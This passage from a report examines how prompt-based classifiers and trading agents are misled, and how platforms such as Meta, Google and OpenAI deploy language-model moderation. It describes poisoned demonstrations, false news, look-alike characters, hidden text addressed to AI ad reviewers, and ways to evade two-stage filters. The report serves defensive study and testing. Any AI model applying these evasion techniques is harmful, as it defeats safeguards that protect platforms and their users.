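Three errors among nine headlines change the average sentiment from positive to slightly negative. The same three errors among 3,000 headlines change the average too little to show after rounding, and an attacker would have to alter about 840 headlines to bring it down to zero.

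Using the median (the middle score) gives limited protection. If the attacker alters only the first headline, the average falls from 0.50 to 0.30, while the median falls from 0.83 to 0.71. But if the attacker alters three, the median drops to −0.29, which is below the average.

Rizvani and colleagues' system traded on the mean of seven daily averages, which cuts the effect of the Nvidia attack from 1.39 to 0.20 but makes it last a week. Every day counts equally, however many headlines it had. Changing the score of a day's only headline from 0.9 to −0.9 would therefore move the weekly figure by 0.26, more than altering all nine Nvidia headlines did. Averaging all the week's headlines together would give days with few headlines less influence.

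A large number of items doesn't protect against errors that all go the same way. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, plus a shared error $b$, then the error in the average has

$$\text{mean } b \quad \text{and standard deviation } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the random part of the average error has a standard deviation of 0.17 for nine headlines and 0.009 for 3,000, while the shared part stays the same size. A poisoned demonstration in a fixed prompt could cause a shared error, because the model sees it with every item. If a health agency counts thousands of tweets a day, a few altered tweets may therefore have little effect on its results, but a few altered demonstrations may distort them much more.

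### How much money the attacks cost

Changing one stock's headlines on a single day reduced the 14-month return of a trading system using FinBERT by an average of 3.7 percentage points when the attack altered names and 3.2 points when it used hidden words. The largest reduction was 17.7 points for both types of attack. One altered-name attack raised the return by 4.6 points because it caused the system to miss a trade that would have lowered the return.

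These are surprisingly large effects for one day's headlines about one of ten stocks. Rizvani and colleagues explain that one changed decision affects the cash available for later trades, so the two simulations drift apart. But a harmless change, such as a missing headline, might have the same effect. The original 19.2% may also have been partly luck, in which case almost any disturbance would tend to lower it. Repeating the simulation with random harmless changes would show how much of the loss came from the attack.

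Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, found a much smaller effect. A single false news item changed the value of a simulated account by an average of $30 or $125, depending on the item's direction. The account held $10,000 of the owner's money and could borrow another $10,000. They concluded that the effect of one bad trade is small compared with ordinary market movements.

Repeated false news had a larger effect, but not always a harmful one. Over two months, a campaign of false good news left the account $1,309 better off on average across six stocks, largely because one of them rose sharply. False bad news cost it $309. The attacker controlled the trades, but whether they made money depended on the market. To profit, the attacker would need money and a brokerage account to trade against the victim, and the study didn't test that.

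### When the label is right and the news is false

If a sentiment classifier labels a false report of a product recall "negative", the label is correct. Neither better classification nor separating data from instructions can therefore prevent manipulation through false reports.

Wang and Saxena tested false news and planted instructions on trading agents, which are language models that read news and price data and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Their main agent used GPT-4o mini and traded 15 US stocks. False news changed 62% of its decisions, and planted instructions changed 14%. As a check that the health study also needed, they repeated each stock's decision ten times without any false news, and none of the 150 decisions changed.

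In further tests on three stocks, one false item changed the decision every time, even when surrounded by up to 240 ordinary headlines. In a system that scored each headline separately and took the average, one item among 241 would move the average by less than 0.01. An agent that reads the whole feed at once can instead base its decision on the most striking item. The ordinary headlines were general market news, though, and none contradicted the false item, as real reporting might.

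The effect depended heavily on wording. When the researchers removed the signs of credibility from one false report but kept the claim the same, its success rate fell from 100% to zero. A filter that blocked reports with those signs would also block genuine breaking news.

Newer models were also vulnerable. Five of the strongest items changed GPT-5's decisions in 45% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item when a marker identified it as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the items looked like ordinary headlines. False news in the real world doesn't come with a marker, so a test that adds one can make a model look much safer than it is.

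In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) simulated one month of trading without fees. An agent that could choose its own tools gained 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with fake news. Another agent, which followed a fixed series of steps, gained 5.8% with fake news. The researchers credit the fixed steps with limiting the damage, but their comparison has no result for that agent without fake news, so it doesn't show how much the fake news affected its gain.

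### False news in real markets

All the losses in these studies are simulated. Real markets have reacted to false news, but the known cases don't show that anyone tampered with a sentiment classifier.

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that US shares lost $136 billion within three minutes. In April 2025, a false report that President Trump might pause new tariffs caused an 8% market swing in about 30 minutes, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). The report apparently began when one person misinterpreted an official's comment. Euronews (2025) traced how it spread through accounts on X to the broadcaster CNBC and the news agency Reuters, both of which later issued corrections.

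Both people and programs acted on these reports, and the price movements don't show how much of the trading was automatic. Only some false reports have a financial motive. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a false report about Farmland Partners, written by people who had bet that the company's share price would fall.

Survey evidence shows only that people in the industry take the risk seriously. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 finance practitioners, nine of whom used AI to score news sentiment or planned to. Twenty-four of the 27 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could lead an AI system to make a wrong trade.

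If many traders use similar models and read the same news, their errors may not cancel out across the market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which every language-model trader received the same misleading commentary. When all the traders were language models, the gap between share prices and their true value was five to seven times its normal size. Real markets have a greater mix of traders and information, so this figure is probably more useful as a warning about shared errors than as a forecast.

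### Protecting the total

Some protections apply to the overall score and don't depend on spotting the false item. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) merges related coverage before scoring it, so a story doesn't gain weight just because many outlets repeat it. This would also stop someone from moving the average by posting the same claim a hundred times, if the software detects the copies. An operator could also require a minimum number of separate stories before a score can trigger a trade or an alert, but the system would then react more slowly to real news.

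Having several models examine the news can help, depending on how they work together. Wang and Saxena had three models analyse the same information from different angles and a fourth combine their assessments for the trading agent. This cut the share of changed decisions from 75% to 9%. When the three models instead debated the news for two rounds before the agent decided, the share was still 74%.

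Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that converts look-alike characters back to ordinary letters before the model reads a headline. It restored all the names they had altered in under a tenth of a second per headline, but an attacker could use characters it doesn't cover. Two trading platforms they tested in 2025, QuantConnect and OpenBB, did no such cleaning by default.

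## Prompt-based review in live use

Researchers built most of the classifiers described so far for experiments. Large companies now use language models to review real content, but the systems they describe publicly differ from the news site's prompt. Most get their rules from a written policy or extra training, not from demonstrations, and other software often decides which texts the model judges.

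These differences affect how far the laboratory results apply to live systems. An attacker can poison demonstrations only if the prompt contains them, but a false claim in a post can mislead any model that reads it.

### A policy in place of examples

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the music service Spotify, describes two ways to automate moderation. In the older one, a model trains on posts that annotators labelled under written guidelines, but never receives the guidelines. In the newer one, the guidelines go into the prompt. The paper illustrates one prompt with the policy alone and another that adds demonstrations, which are examples of posts that do and don't break the policy.

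A badly phrased sentence in a policy prompt can affect every verdict, whereas in a training set of thousands of labelled posts, the other labels can outweigh one annotator's misreading. To find out how much phrasing matters, the Spotify researchers worked with moderators from a large music platform to label 2,115 real playlist requests. They then had GPT-4o mini classify the requests under several versions of the policy with nearly the same meaning.

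The version of the prompt with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy version was the least. Two others, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, averaged 78.9% and 79.0% accuracy, a difference small enough to be chance, but they gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. A platform that switched between them would see almost no change in its accuracy figures, but it would block some requests it had previously allowed.

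Adding information to the policy, such as facts and examples, raised average accuracy, though the effect varied by category. The wordy version's poor score is therefore not a reason to keep a policy short.

Palla and colleagues caution that their set-up doesn't represent a production system, so the paper isn't evidence of what Spotify runs. They describe current practice as hybrid, with human moderators working alongside the models and overseeing them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that people should stay involved because the meaning of a post depends on context, time and intention, and because moderation needs deliberation and appeals.

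### OpenAI's reviewer and the filter in front of it

In October 2025, OpenAI released two downloadable models for this kind of review. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that each model takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, could write a policy on posts about cheating. The developer decides whether and how to act on the verdict. The chat platform Discord was an early tester, but that doesn't show that it uses the models for moderation.

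OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI first trained it by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, so its verdicts depend on that training as well as on the policy in the prompt. The tool checks images and videos while OpenAI's systems are generating them and can block them without human review. Safety checks of this kind have used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. Much of what Safety Reasoner judges is the output of OpenAI's own models, so a user who wants to mislead it usually has to do so through another model.

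OpenAI reports that the released models applied several policies at once more accurately than a version of GPT-5, but did marginally worse on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The announcement gives no separate result for texts written to mislead the classifier. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* includes an initial test in several languages, but it covers ordinary chat, and OpenAI says it does not directly assess classification under a policy. A forum with posts in Polish would therefore need to run its own test.

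The models are also too slow and costly to run on everything. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner judges only that. If the first stage passes on a share $R_1$ of the harmful texts and the second flags a share $R_2$ of those it receives, the whole system has recall

$$R = R_1 \times R_2$$

Suppose the first stage passes on 98% of harmful texts and the second flags 90% of those. Recall is then about 88%. False alarm rates multiply in the same way, which is the appeal of using two stages. If the first stage passes on 20% of harmless texts and the second flags 5% of those, only 1% of harmless texts are flagged.

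The arrangement works less well against someone trying to evade it, because both classifiers must flag a text and an author needs to mislead only one. Using two kinds of classifier makes evasion harder only if the platform acts when either one flags the text. If a manipulated text cuts $R_2$ to 20%, overall recall falls to about 20% however good the first stage is. An operator could recover some of the benefit by sending human reviewers any text that the first classifier rated as very likely harmful but the language model cleared.

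### Google's advertisements

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier and larger example from Google, a system for finding sexual content in image advertisements. Of 400 million images collected over 30 days, the system sent about 400,000 to a language model that can also process images. Other software selected these by finding images that resembled known violations or came from accounts with past violations, then removing duplicates and sampling for variety.

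Policy experts wrote the question for the model and tested different wordings on a small labelled set. The engineers then used soft-prompt tuning, which trains a short string of numbers, not readable as words, that is added to the question to steer the model towards the right answers. The paper mentions in-context learning but doesn't describe any demonstrations. The labelled images affect the verdicts through the trained numbers instead, so the system is somewhere between a prompt-based classifier and a fine-tuned one.

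Once the model had labelled an image, the software copied the label to near-identical images, which doubled the number of advertisements marked as violations. The system found about twice as many violations as an earlier non-language model, with better precision, and helped cut views of image advertisements that broke this policy by more than 15%. Qiao and colleagues don't give the precision or recall figures.

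Copying verdicts increases the effect of each one. The software also removes images that the model has already reviewed, to avoid repeating work, so the model may never re-examine a violating image that it wrongly cleared.

Google has since expanded its use of language models in ad review. According to *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, its Gemini models also weigh signals such as the account's age, its behaviour and patterns across a campaign. These signals make evasion harder than in the laboratory tests, where the classifier had only the text, because rewriting an advertisement doesn't change the account's age.

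According to TechWyse's *Google’s 2025 Ads Safety Report*, by the end of 2025 Google was reviewing most Responsive Search Ads, a common type of search advertisement, as soon as advertisers submitted them. Quick review can stop a scam before anyone sees it. It may also give a dishonest advertiser quick feedback on each draft, though repeated refusals could expose the account.

Google says its systems caught over 99% of violating advertisements before they ran, and its *Ads Safety Report* says wrongful suspensions of advertisers fell by 80% in a year. The 99% figure covers all of Google's systems, so it doesn't measure Gemini's recall. Calculating that figure also requires counting the violations that got through, and Google can count only those it later found or estimated. An advertisement that evaded the model and every later check wouldn't lower the figure.

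### Meta's move away from human review

Meta has gone furthest in public towards replacing human reviewers. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) recounts that in January 2025 Meta planned to have language models give "a second opinion on some content". By May, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it was also using them to remove posts from the human review queue when it was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rule.

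Letting a model take posts out of the review queue saves reviewers a lot of time, but this is also where a misled model could do the most harm, because a person may never see those posts. A more cautious system lets a classifier add restrictions but never lift them. Requiring high confidence is weak protection, since misled models often gave confident answers in the news-sorting tests by Yao and colleagues. Meta limits the practice to "certain circumstances", which the report doesn't specify.

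Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described a transition to newer models "over the next few years". The transition seems to have moved faster than that. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relayed a Financial Times report that language models had replaced about half of the requests for human review, and that Meta wanted to replace more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta had also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Such a switch can change which texts mislead the system, so results from the old model wouldn't establish how robust the new one is.

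Meta's public descriptions emphasise training more than prompts. Meta says it trained models on its Community Standards (its rules for users), and The Decoder reports that the models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. That makes them resemble fine-tuned classifiers, though the policy may also be in the prompt. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains the division of labour but doesn't mention prompts or demonstrations.

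Meta says an AI system takes the lead only after it has outperformed existing methods in every test, and that people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, Meta's systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Its later figures show a smaller average improvement, with 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and 10% more violations found. These are Meta's own tests, and the averages don't show how the models handle posts written to mislead them.

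In March 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the possible benefits of the company's latest approach. But they urged it to release the results of its testing and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

Some employees dispute the favourable account. One told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts and that the rollout had too little oversight. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays similar criticism that staff gave the Guardian, including that the systems struggle with nuance outside English. Meta rejects that description and says users can appeal.

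Nearly all these complaints are about wrongful removals. This is to be expected whatever the true mix of errors, because people tend to complain when their harmless posts are removed, while a drug seller whose advertisement stays up has no reason to.

Meta's statistics have a similar gap. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, so it would stay the same if twice as many sellers evaded the filter.

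Prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content, is more informative because it includes posts the filters missed. Meta reports that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because many people who post such material want to avoid detection. But it is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and prevalence depends on how reviewers label the samples. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta attributed an apparent rise in prevalence across several categories largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

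Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a terrorist organisation that tried to re-establish itself on the company's platforms. Meta removed about 9,000 of the organisation's accounts and other assets, and deployed automated enforcement based on language models to stop it from returning. The total covers the whole operation, so it doesn't show how much the models found or missed.

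### Text addressed to the reviewer

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the clearest public case of someone trying to influence an AI reviewer through the content it was reviewing. A scam web page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained text, hidden from human visitors, that was meant to make an AI ad checker approve the page.

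Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind, and counted 24 separate attempts on the page. An attacker who knew what worked would have little need for so many, so this looks more like a zero-query attacker trying several approaches at once.

The case does not count as a successful evasion. Unit 42 discussed it again in a broader report, which VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* dates to 3 March 2026. A heading in the report calls it a "bypass", but Unit 42 writes beneath it that it knows of no confirmed instance in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad-checking system. Unit 42 rates attempts to get past AI moderation as high severity, but it bases the ratings on the attackers' intent because it had limited evidence of what succeeded. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in presenting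 them as serious.

The earlier real-world cases in the report were mostly minor or anecdotal. They included CVs of the kind David C describes and academic papers containing text meant to influence their reviews.

Google and the security company Forcepoint have also found instructions to AI systems hidden in ordinary web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google searched a collection that takes in 2 to 3 billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections. The search left out social media, so it reveals little about the posts that a platform such as Facebook moderates.

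Searching for hidden instructions would also miss most self-description and dilution. Anyone looking through a collection of pages would mistake a post altered in those ways for an ordinary one that a filter had missed.

The Spotify paper provides slight evidence that users try to manipulate live systems. One of its labels for playlist requests was "jailbreak", meaning an attempt to make a model ignore its restrictions. Such requests would have targeted the playlist tool, not a moderator, and the paper doesn't report whether any worked. A moderation system could also use such a label and treat the attempt itself as a violation.

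An outsider usually can't tell why a forbidden post is still online. The person who posted it may have caused a language model to misclassify it, another filter may have failed, or the platform may not have reviewed it. The platform could find out from its logs, but it has little reason to publish a method that others could copy.

Even a platform's own statistics can fail to show how often people get violating posts through by misleading the language model. If 0.08% of views are of violating posts, a random sample of 100,000 views will contain about 80 of them. Suppose that four of those 80 got through because their authors had misled the model. Reviewers who label the sample will record that all 80 broke the rules, but the four will look like any other miss unless someone checks each post's original text and the model's verdict.

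## What an organisation has to check and answer for

Violating posts are rare on a live site, so a classifier that does well on a balanced test set can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags there.

### A million posts, one in a hundred illicit

The illicit-promotion classifier that He and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 95.7% and a false positive rate of 13.4%. If a platform ran it on a million posts a day and 1% of them were illicit, the classifier would catch 9,570 of the 10,000 illicit posts. It would also flag 132,660 of the 990,000 harmless posts, so only 6.7% of its flags would be correct.

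DeepSeek V3.1 raised fewer false alarms in the same test but missed more illicit texts.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.7% | 74.8% |
| False positive rate | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| Illicit posts caught | 9,570 | 7,480 |
| Illicit posts missed | 430 | 2,520 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 132,660 | 64,350 |
| Precision on the million posts | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Precision on the balanced test set | 86.6% | 91.3% |

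The last two rows differ so much because the balance between right and wrong flags depends on the platform as well as the classifier:

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}} \times \frac{\text{illicit posts}}{\text{harmless posts}}$$

The first fraction on the right is about 7 for Llama and 11.5 for DeepSeek. The second is 1 in a balanced test set, where it has no effect, but 1/99 on this platform. At the same recall, the Llama classifier would need a false positive rate of just under 1% for half of its flags here to be correct, and about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

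The test set is also too small to confirm a rate that low. He and colleagues kept a fifth of their 5,600 texts for evaluation, which included about 560 harmless texts. As a rule of thumb, an error rate of up to $3/n$ is still plausible after $n$ cases with no errors. Even with no errors on the 560 harmless texts, the false positive rate could be 0.5%, or more than 5,000 false alarms a day.

The 6.7% figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the harmless texts in the test came from research on illicit promotion and may be harder to classify than everyday posts. In the field test on tweets, precision was 68.7%. If 1% of those tweets were illicit, that precision would require a false positive rate of only about 0.4%, so either the harmless tweets were much easier to classify or more than 1% of the tweets were illicit. An operator has to measure both the false positive rate and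 the share of illicit content in its own posts.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran a larger test of publicly available hate speech detectors on real posts. It used random tweets from a single day in September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled every tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful. The detectors were scored by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The mean score was 87.2% on sentences written to test known difficulties, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

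One detector was Llama 3.1 8B with an instruction and no demonstrations. In English, it scored 88.5% on the written sentences, 38.8% on the academic datasets and 4.6% on the random tweets. Trained detectors usually did better, though the best reached only 10.1% on the same tweets.

Rarity wasn't the only cause. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best detectors rated most hateful were offensive but not hateful, and others merely quoted or discussed hate speech. In most of the languages and countries, academic datasets also contained less political hate than Twitter did. Detectors did better where the groups covered by academic datasets matched those that people attacked, but more labelled data made no significant difference. That suggests choosing demonstrations that reflect the abuse on the operator's own site, although Tonneau and colleagues didn't test demonstrations. Their scores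 for individual countries are rough because some samples had very few hateful tweets, with only 31 for Kenya.

### Deciding, referring or teaching

An operator can let the prompt-based classifier decide whether a post stays up, or have it refer posts to human reviewers. The operator can also use it to find new patterns and label examples for a smaller trained classifier, which then screens most posts. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026), a study of illicit promotion, recommends the third option for platforms with an established moderation system.

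| Arrangement | Cost | Delay | Failure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt decides alone | A long prompt for every post, few staff | Usually seconds | False alarms become removals, and nobody reviews a misled verdict |
| The prompt refers posts to reviewers | The same prompts, plus reviewers' time | Hours or days for referred posts | Posts that mislead the model never reach a reviewer, and false alarms can swamp the queue |
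| The prompt finds patterns and labels data for a trained classifier | Prompts for a sample of posts, plus label checks and retraining | Very short for each post, but days or weeks to learn a new pattern | The trained classifier can learn the prompt's mistakes |

If a prompt has 32 demonstrations, each as long as the post, the model processes about 33 times as much text as the post alone. Software can process a fixed set of demonstrations once and reuse the result, but retrieval gives each post a different set. Running the prompt on only 2% of the million posts would cut the computing used for it by 98%.

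Moderating by the prompt's output alone would remove 132,660 harmless posts a day in the Llama example. Tonneau and colleagues advise against fully automatic moderation with public detectors because they flag harmless posts and miss a lot of hate speech. Relying on the prompt alone is easier to defend when mistakes do little harm, as in a personal feed where the user can still open a hidden post. Wu and colleagues would also accept in-context learning as the main detector while an operator with little labelled data collects more.

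Having people review flagged posts prevents many wrongful removals but can take a lot of work. At 30 seconds per post, reviewing the 142,230 posts that Llama flagged would take about 1,185 hours, or a seven-hour day for around 170 reviewers. Reviewing DeepSeek's flags would take about half as long, but reviewers would never see the 2,520 illicit posts it missed.

Tonneau and colleagues found a similar trade-off for hate speech. To catch more than 80% of it with the best public detectors, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which in English meant 5.1 million a day. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20% to 40% in most languages and countries. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, reports that a small team did better, catching 60% of the hate speech by reviewing 1% of tweets, or about 9,200 a day. Reviewing ten times as many raised that to only 76%.

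A second classifier can shorten the queue. Suppose it keeps 90% of the illicit posts that Llama flagged but only 5% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of Llama's. About 8,600 illicit posts and 6,600 harmless ones remain. Precision rises from 6.7% to 56%, while recall falls from 96% to 86%. A manipulated post can escape review if either classifier labels it harmless, so reviewers also need to check some of the posts on which the two disagree.

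Wu and colleagues recommend that the prompt flag unfamiliar or disguised posts, human experts label them, and the operator use the labels to retrain a small, fast classifier. They also suggest that the language model could write labels and reasons for a smaller model to train on, but leave this to future work. They didn't measure how well either process works over repeated rounds, or whether errors build up.

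Human checks on the training data matter here. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that training texts generated by a manipulated model can corrupt the classifier that learns from them, and wrong labels from a misled model could do similar damage. The operator can have people approve new examples and their labels before each round of training, then test the retrained classifier on posts that people labelled without seeing the model's answers.

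### Testing the classifier as an attacker would

Ordinary test sets contain few texts written to make a prompted model misclassify them, so the operator has to make some. It can take posts that people have judged harmful and alter them to exploit self-description, layout confusion and dilution. It can then measure recall separately for each kind, because an average could hide the complete failure of one defence.

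A measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way when the test uses 200 altered posts of one kind, and about 11 points when it uses 50. It helps if someone other than the prompt's author alters some of the posts, and if the team keeps those posts out of the demonstrations. Otherwise, a good result may show only that the prompt handles the tricks its author thought of.

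The operator also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the instruction, the demonstrations, the template or the software that builds the prompt. When Wu and colleagues removed the labels from the demonstrations, the false positive rate rose from 8% to 42%. A programming error that dropped the labels could have the same effect on a live site.

Changing the model can also lead to answers that aren't permitted labels at all. The small Gemma model that Wu and colleagues tried gave such answers in up to 59% of cases, and they dropped it from the study. An operator therefore has to count unusable answers as well as wrong ones, and decide what happens to a post when the answer is unusable.

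Adding demonstrations can also lower accuracy. The three small models that He and colleagues compared usually did best with 16 to 32 demonstrations, not the maximum of 128. A moderator who adds a demonstration for every complaint may gradually make the classifier worse. Comparing the old and new verdicts post by post can reveal changes that leave overall accuracy the same.

An organisation needs separate results for each language. In Wu and colleagues' collection of illicit texts sorted by category, 68% were in Chinese and 20% in English, so a high average score is little evidence of how well a system classifies posts in Spanish. Tonneau and colleagues found that the best detectors averaged 23.1% on tweets in five European languages but 9.3% on those in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

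A supplier may update a rented model even when the operator has changed nothing. The operator can ask for a fixed version, if the supplier offers one, and run the tests on a schedule as well as after making its own changes.

### Watching the live system

All three alterations in the evasion study make a post longer, and some versions use formatting to hide text from readers. Software can check whether a post is unusually long for its kind and whether the classifier received text that the site doesn't display. Hidden text is the stronger sign of evasion, because few honest users have a reason to add a paragraph that nobody can see.

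Like the classifier, an alert can have a low error rate and still flag many harmless posts. On the platform with a million posts a day, 990,000 of them harmless, an alert that fired on 1% of the harmless posts would produce 9,900 false alarms a day. Long posts are often innocent, so it is better to use an alert to send a post for a second check than to remove it.

Alerts find only the kinds of manipulation that someone anticipated, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of posts, including ones that the classifier passed. The sample has to be large. In the Llama example, the classifier passed 857,770 posts, of which 430 were illicit, so a random sample of 1,000 passed posts would usually contain no illicit ones.

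Wei (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommends stratified sampling, which uses classifiers to divide posts into groups so that reviewers can check more of those likely to contain violations. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ passed posts, and reviewers find $m_h$ violations among the $n_h$ they check, the estimated number of missed violations is

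$$\sum_h N_h \, \frac{m_h}{n_h}$$

Suppose a separate trained classifier marks 10,000 of the passed posts as suspicious. Reviewers check 1,000 of them and find 40 illicit posts, which suggests about 400 in the whole group. They check 2,000 of the remaining 847,770 and find none. The estimated total is therefore 400 missed posts, which gives a recall of 96%.

But a rate of up to 0.15% is still plausible after finding none in 2,000. That could mean another 1,270 missed posts and recall as low as 85%. Posts that misled both classifiers would be in this larger group, so the operator can't save money by ignoring it. Reviewers will also judge more fairly if they don't know what the classifier decided.

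Access control matters as much as any test. The operator can require a second person to approve any change to the pool, instruction or template. It also needs to keep every approved version so it can restore the last one that passed its tests.

That older version is one possible fallback if tests fail, an attack succeeds or the supplier withdraws the model. If the attack also works on the old prompt, the operator needs a trained classifier or another filter that can take over. People can't realistically review a million posts a day, but they could take the most serious categories. Someone on duty needs the authority to make the switch. The operator can then use its logs to find the affected posts and judge them again.

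### Error rates, reasons and complaints in EU law

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, may require an operator to publish some of these figures and explain individual decisions. It covers online services that carry or store other people's content, and three of its articles apply directly to automated moderation.

Article 15 requires regular public reports on moderation. If automated tools are used, the reports must describe their purposes and any safeguards, and include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

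"Rate of error" can mean several things. The Llama classifier in the example misses 4% of illicit posts, misjudges 13% of all posts and is wrong in 93% of its flags. A company could truthfully call any of these its error rate. Overall accuracy is no more helpful, because a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate on this platform, compared with 87% for the Llama classifier. In a case study of Reddit, Wei found that the Act allows several ways of reporting even recall.

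A useful report would give precision and recall, state the share of posts that broke the rules, and explain how the company chose the posts it checked. Article 42 also requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, which could expose the kind of gap that Tonneau and colleagues found. Article 15 doesn't specifically require recall on manipulated posts, but a company could publish it separately without revealing which alterations it tested.

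Article 17 requires a service that removes or restricts a post to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must identify the law or rule involved, the facts behind the decision and any use of automated means. A label of "illicit" or "benign" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify the rule that the post broke. The operator would need a classifier or a person to name the category. If the model writes its own reasons, they can reveal the examples in its prompt and may not describe what produced the label.

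There is an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which would cover some spam campaigns but not every illicit advertisement. The operator would still depend on having classified the content correctly.

Article 20 requires online platforms, again with an exemption for most small companies, to let users complain about moderation decisions. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which can't be fully automated. A platform may therefore use a prompted model to remove posts, but it can't rely on a model alone to decide appeals. If users complained about 5% of the 132,660 wrongly removed posts, staff would have more than 6,600 complaints to deal with from a single day.

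People who reported a post can also complain if the platform decides to leave it up. These complaints help the operator find violations the classifier missed, regardless of how confident the classifier was. They don't cover every missed violation, because readers who want to buy an advertised product may not report the advertisement.

### When the AI Act applies

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals with attacks more directly than the DSA does. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures against poisoned data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These categories cover most attacks on prompt-based classifiers.

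Most of the classifiers discussed so far would fall outside the high-risk category. Annex III to the EU AI Act lists the sensitive uses that can make a stand-alone system high-risk. National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds biometrics, migration and access to essential services. The list doesn't include ordinary content moderation, tracking public sentiment or trading shares.

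By contrast, a classifier that screens job applications is in a high-risk field, because employment is on the list. The hidden text in a CV that David C describes would then be a legal concern as well as a technical one. A classifier that sorts patients' messages by urgency could also count as high-risk if it were part of a regulated medical device. Some systems in the listed fields are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk, but the provider has to document that assessment before putting the system on the market.

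EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, lists the AI Act as in force, but its requirements for high-risk AI don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date can generally continue without meeting the new requirements until their design changes significantly. It's unclear whether replacing the demonstrations in a classifier's prompt counts as such a change. It can alter the classifier's verdicts as much as retraining would, but a lawyer might not call it a change of design.

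The amended Article 10 requires developers who train models to meet quality standards for their training, validation and testing data. Other developers must meet the standards only for testing data. A company that builds a CV screener by prompting an existing model does no training itself, so on one reading the standards would not cover the demonstrations in its prompt, even though these determine the screener's verdicts. Article 15 would still require the company to protect the system against manipulation.

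The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. An organisation planning such a system could use this agreement to secure advance notice of model updates and enough access to test each one. Products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap.

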